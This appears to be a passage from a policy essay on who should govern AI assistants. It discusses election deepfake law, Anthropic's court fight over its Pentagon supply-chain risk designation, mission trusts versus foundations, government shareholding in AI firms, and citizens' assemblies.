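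Penalties after an election come too late to protect it. In January 2024 a consultant used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to tell New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The US Federal Communications Commission ruled that such calls were illegal and fined the consultant $6 million, but a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges. The commission's ruling does not cover text conversations. Courts can annul an election, as Romania's constitutional court did in 2024 over an online influence campaign, but doing so cancels millions of honest votes.

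American law also limits how the government can regulate political speech. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one of them under the First Amendment. A law that required chatbots to be politically neutral would face the same objection, and officials would have to decide what counts as neutral. Requiring companies to publish changes to their chatbots' hidden instructions and election sources would be easier to defend, because it would not regulate what the chatbots say.

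### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government that can decide what an assistant says, or what the military does with it, can threaten democracy as much as a company can. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might expose military systems to sabotage or spying. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

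Anthropic challenged the government's two parallel designations, made under different laws, in separate courts. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, so the designation remained in force under one law but not the other.

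The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning could apply to many other developers. Safety oversight requires that a developer be able to change or withdraw a model, and bodies like OpenAI's safety committee exist to use that ability. If the ability counts as a threat, a company with strong independent oversight could look like a worse supplier than one that hands over its model without further oversight.

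The government has a serious argument against letting Anthropic veto military operations. Voters choose the president and Congress, who answer for how the army fights, and nobody elected Anthropic. Such a veto would give a company power that most democracies deny even to generals. But declining to sell a product for certain uses is different from vetoing an operation, because the Pentagon can buy from another supplier. Punishing the refusal is harder to justify, and it discourages other suppliers from refusing. Congress could settle the underlying question by setting limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind every supplier.

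### Can a mission body resist a government?

Anthropic's executives led the refusal. The trust could support them only indirectly, by retaining directors who agreed. The company's legal form may still have helped, since directors of a public benefit corporation can give up a contract for its mission with little fear of a lawsuit, and the founders' votes protect them from impatient investors. Neither feature is essential. Google, an ordinary company, let a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage lapse after staff protested in 2018, but in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Money also matters, since Anthropic could refuse and still complete a record stock market listing that November, which a small company dependent on defense contracts could not have done.

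Officials may find it easier to put pressure on a foundation than on a trust. The OpenAI Foundation depends on its tax exemption, and in 2025 Trump threatened to take away Harvard University's after the university resisted his demands. Federal law forbids a president to order a tax audit of a particular organization, but a threat can work without an audit. State attorneys general can also take a charity to court, which protects the public only if they use that power for the public's benefit. Anthropic's trust has no charitable status to lose. Its trustees are subject to little supervision, which makes it hard for the public to hold them to account but also gives officials fewer ways to pressure them.

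### Should the government own shares?

OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government 5% of their shares would give the government a financial interest in companies it oversees. At OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 5% would be worth about $62.5 billion, or roughly $180 for each American. Supporters can argue that the public would share in the profits of a technology built partly on its writing, which was also one purpose of OpenAI's abandoned profit cap.

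If the government held 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would profit from companies it is supposed to investigate. Like other investors in both, it would also gain if they avoided a price war. The stake would not let it choose directors at either company, but officials can ask for more than ordinary shares. In 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel and obtained a special share in U.S. Steel with a veto over major decisions. A special share like this in OpenAI would give a politician, alongside the OpenAI Foundation, a say over a product that answers voters' questions about politicians.

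A fund run independently of ministers could reduce these problems. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend. An AI fund could hold non-voting shares and pay the public a similar dividend, though governments would still feel some pressure to protect its value. A tax on profits would raise money without making the state a shareholder.

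### Is a trust or a foundation democratic?

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's Foundation is democratic in the ordinary sense, because their members choose their own successors and the public cannot vote them out or require them to explain their decisions. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances among the people, the state, companies and AI systems themselves. In their framework, a trust that a company created is part of the company, even if its trustees are public-spirited.

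Judges and central bankers are unelected, as Anthropic's trustees are, but democracies accept them because elected politicians create their offices, appoint them and can change the law they apply. Ben Bernanke needed a presidential nomination and the Senate's approval to chair the Federal Reserve, but neither to become an Anthropic trustee. As chair he testified to Congress twice a year, while as a trustee he has no duty to explain his votes in public.

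Trustees therefore have a good claim to restrain their own company but a weak claim to make decisions for society. They can reasonably choose directors who would stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, as any owner could. It is harder to justify letting them decide how an assistant used by millions should treat abortion or immigration. The same is true of managers at Google or Meta, who answer to shareholders. A legislature could give the trustees more legitimacy by requiring them to publish their decisions and letting an outside body appoint some of them.

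### Attempts to give the public a say

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the public's rules matched Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one research model on each set of rules, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias and did equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic did not give the public control over the version of Claude it sells.

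In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge its models' replies and changed some of its rules to match their preferences. It rejected other preferences, including one for letting ChatGPT write tailored political content on request, which it feared would allow persuasion on a large scale. The persuasion experiments suggest that this refusal was sensible, but the company chose the questions and made the final decisions.

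Citizens' assemblies offer a stronger model. In 2016, Ireland's government convened 99 people chosen to reflect the population, and their recommendation on abortion led to a binding referendum in 2018. A similar panel could set the rules for how AI assistants answer questions about elections, or choose one or two of Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors. It would need a budget the companies do not control, and a law or contract requiring them to follow its decisions or explain publicly why they had not.
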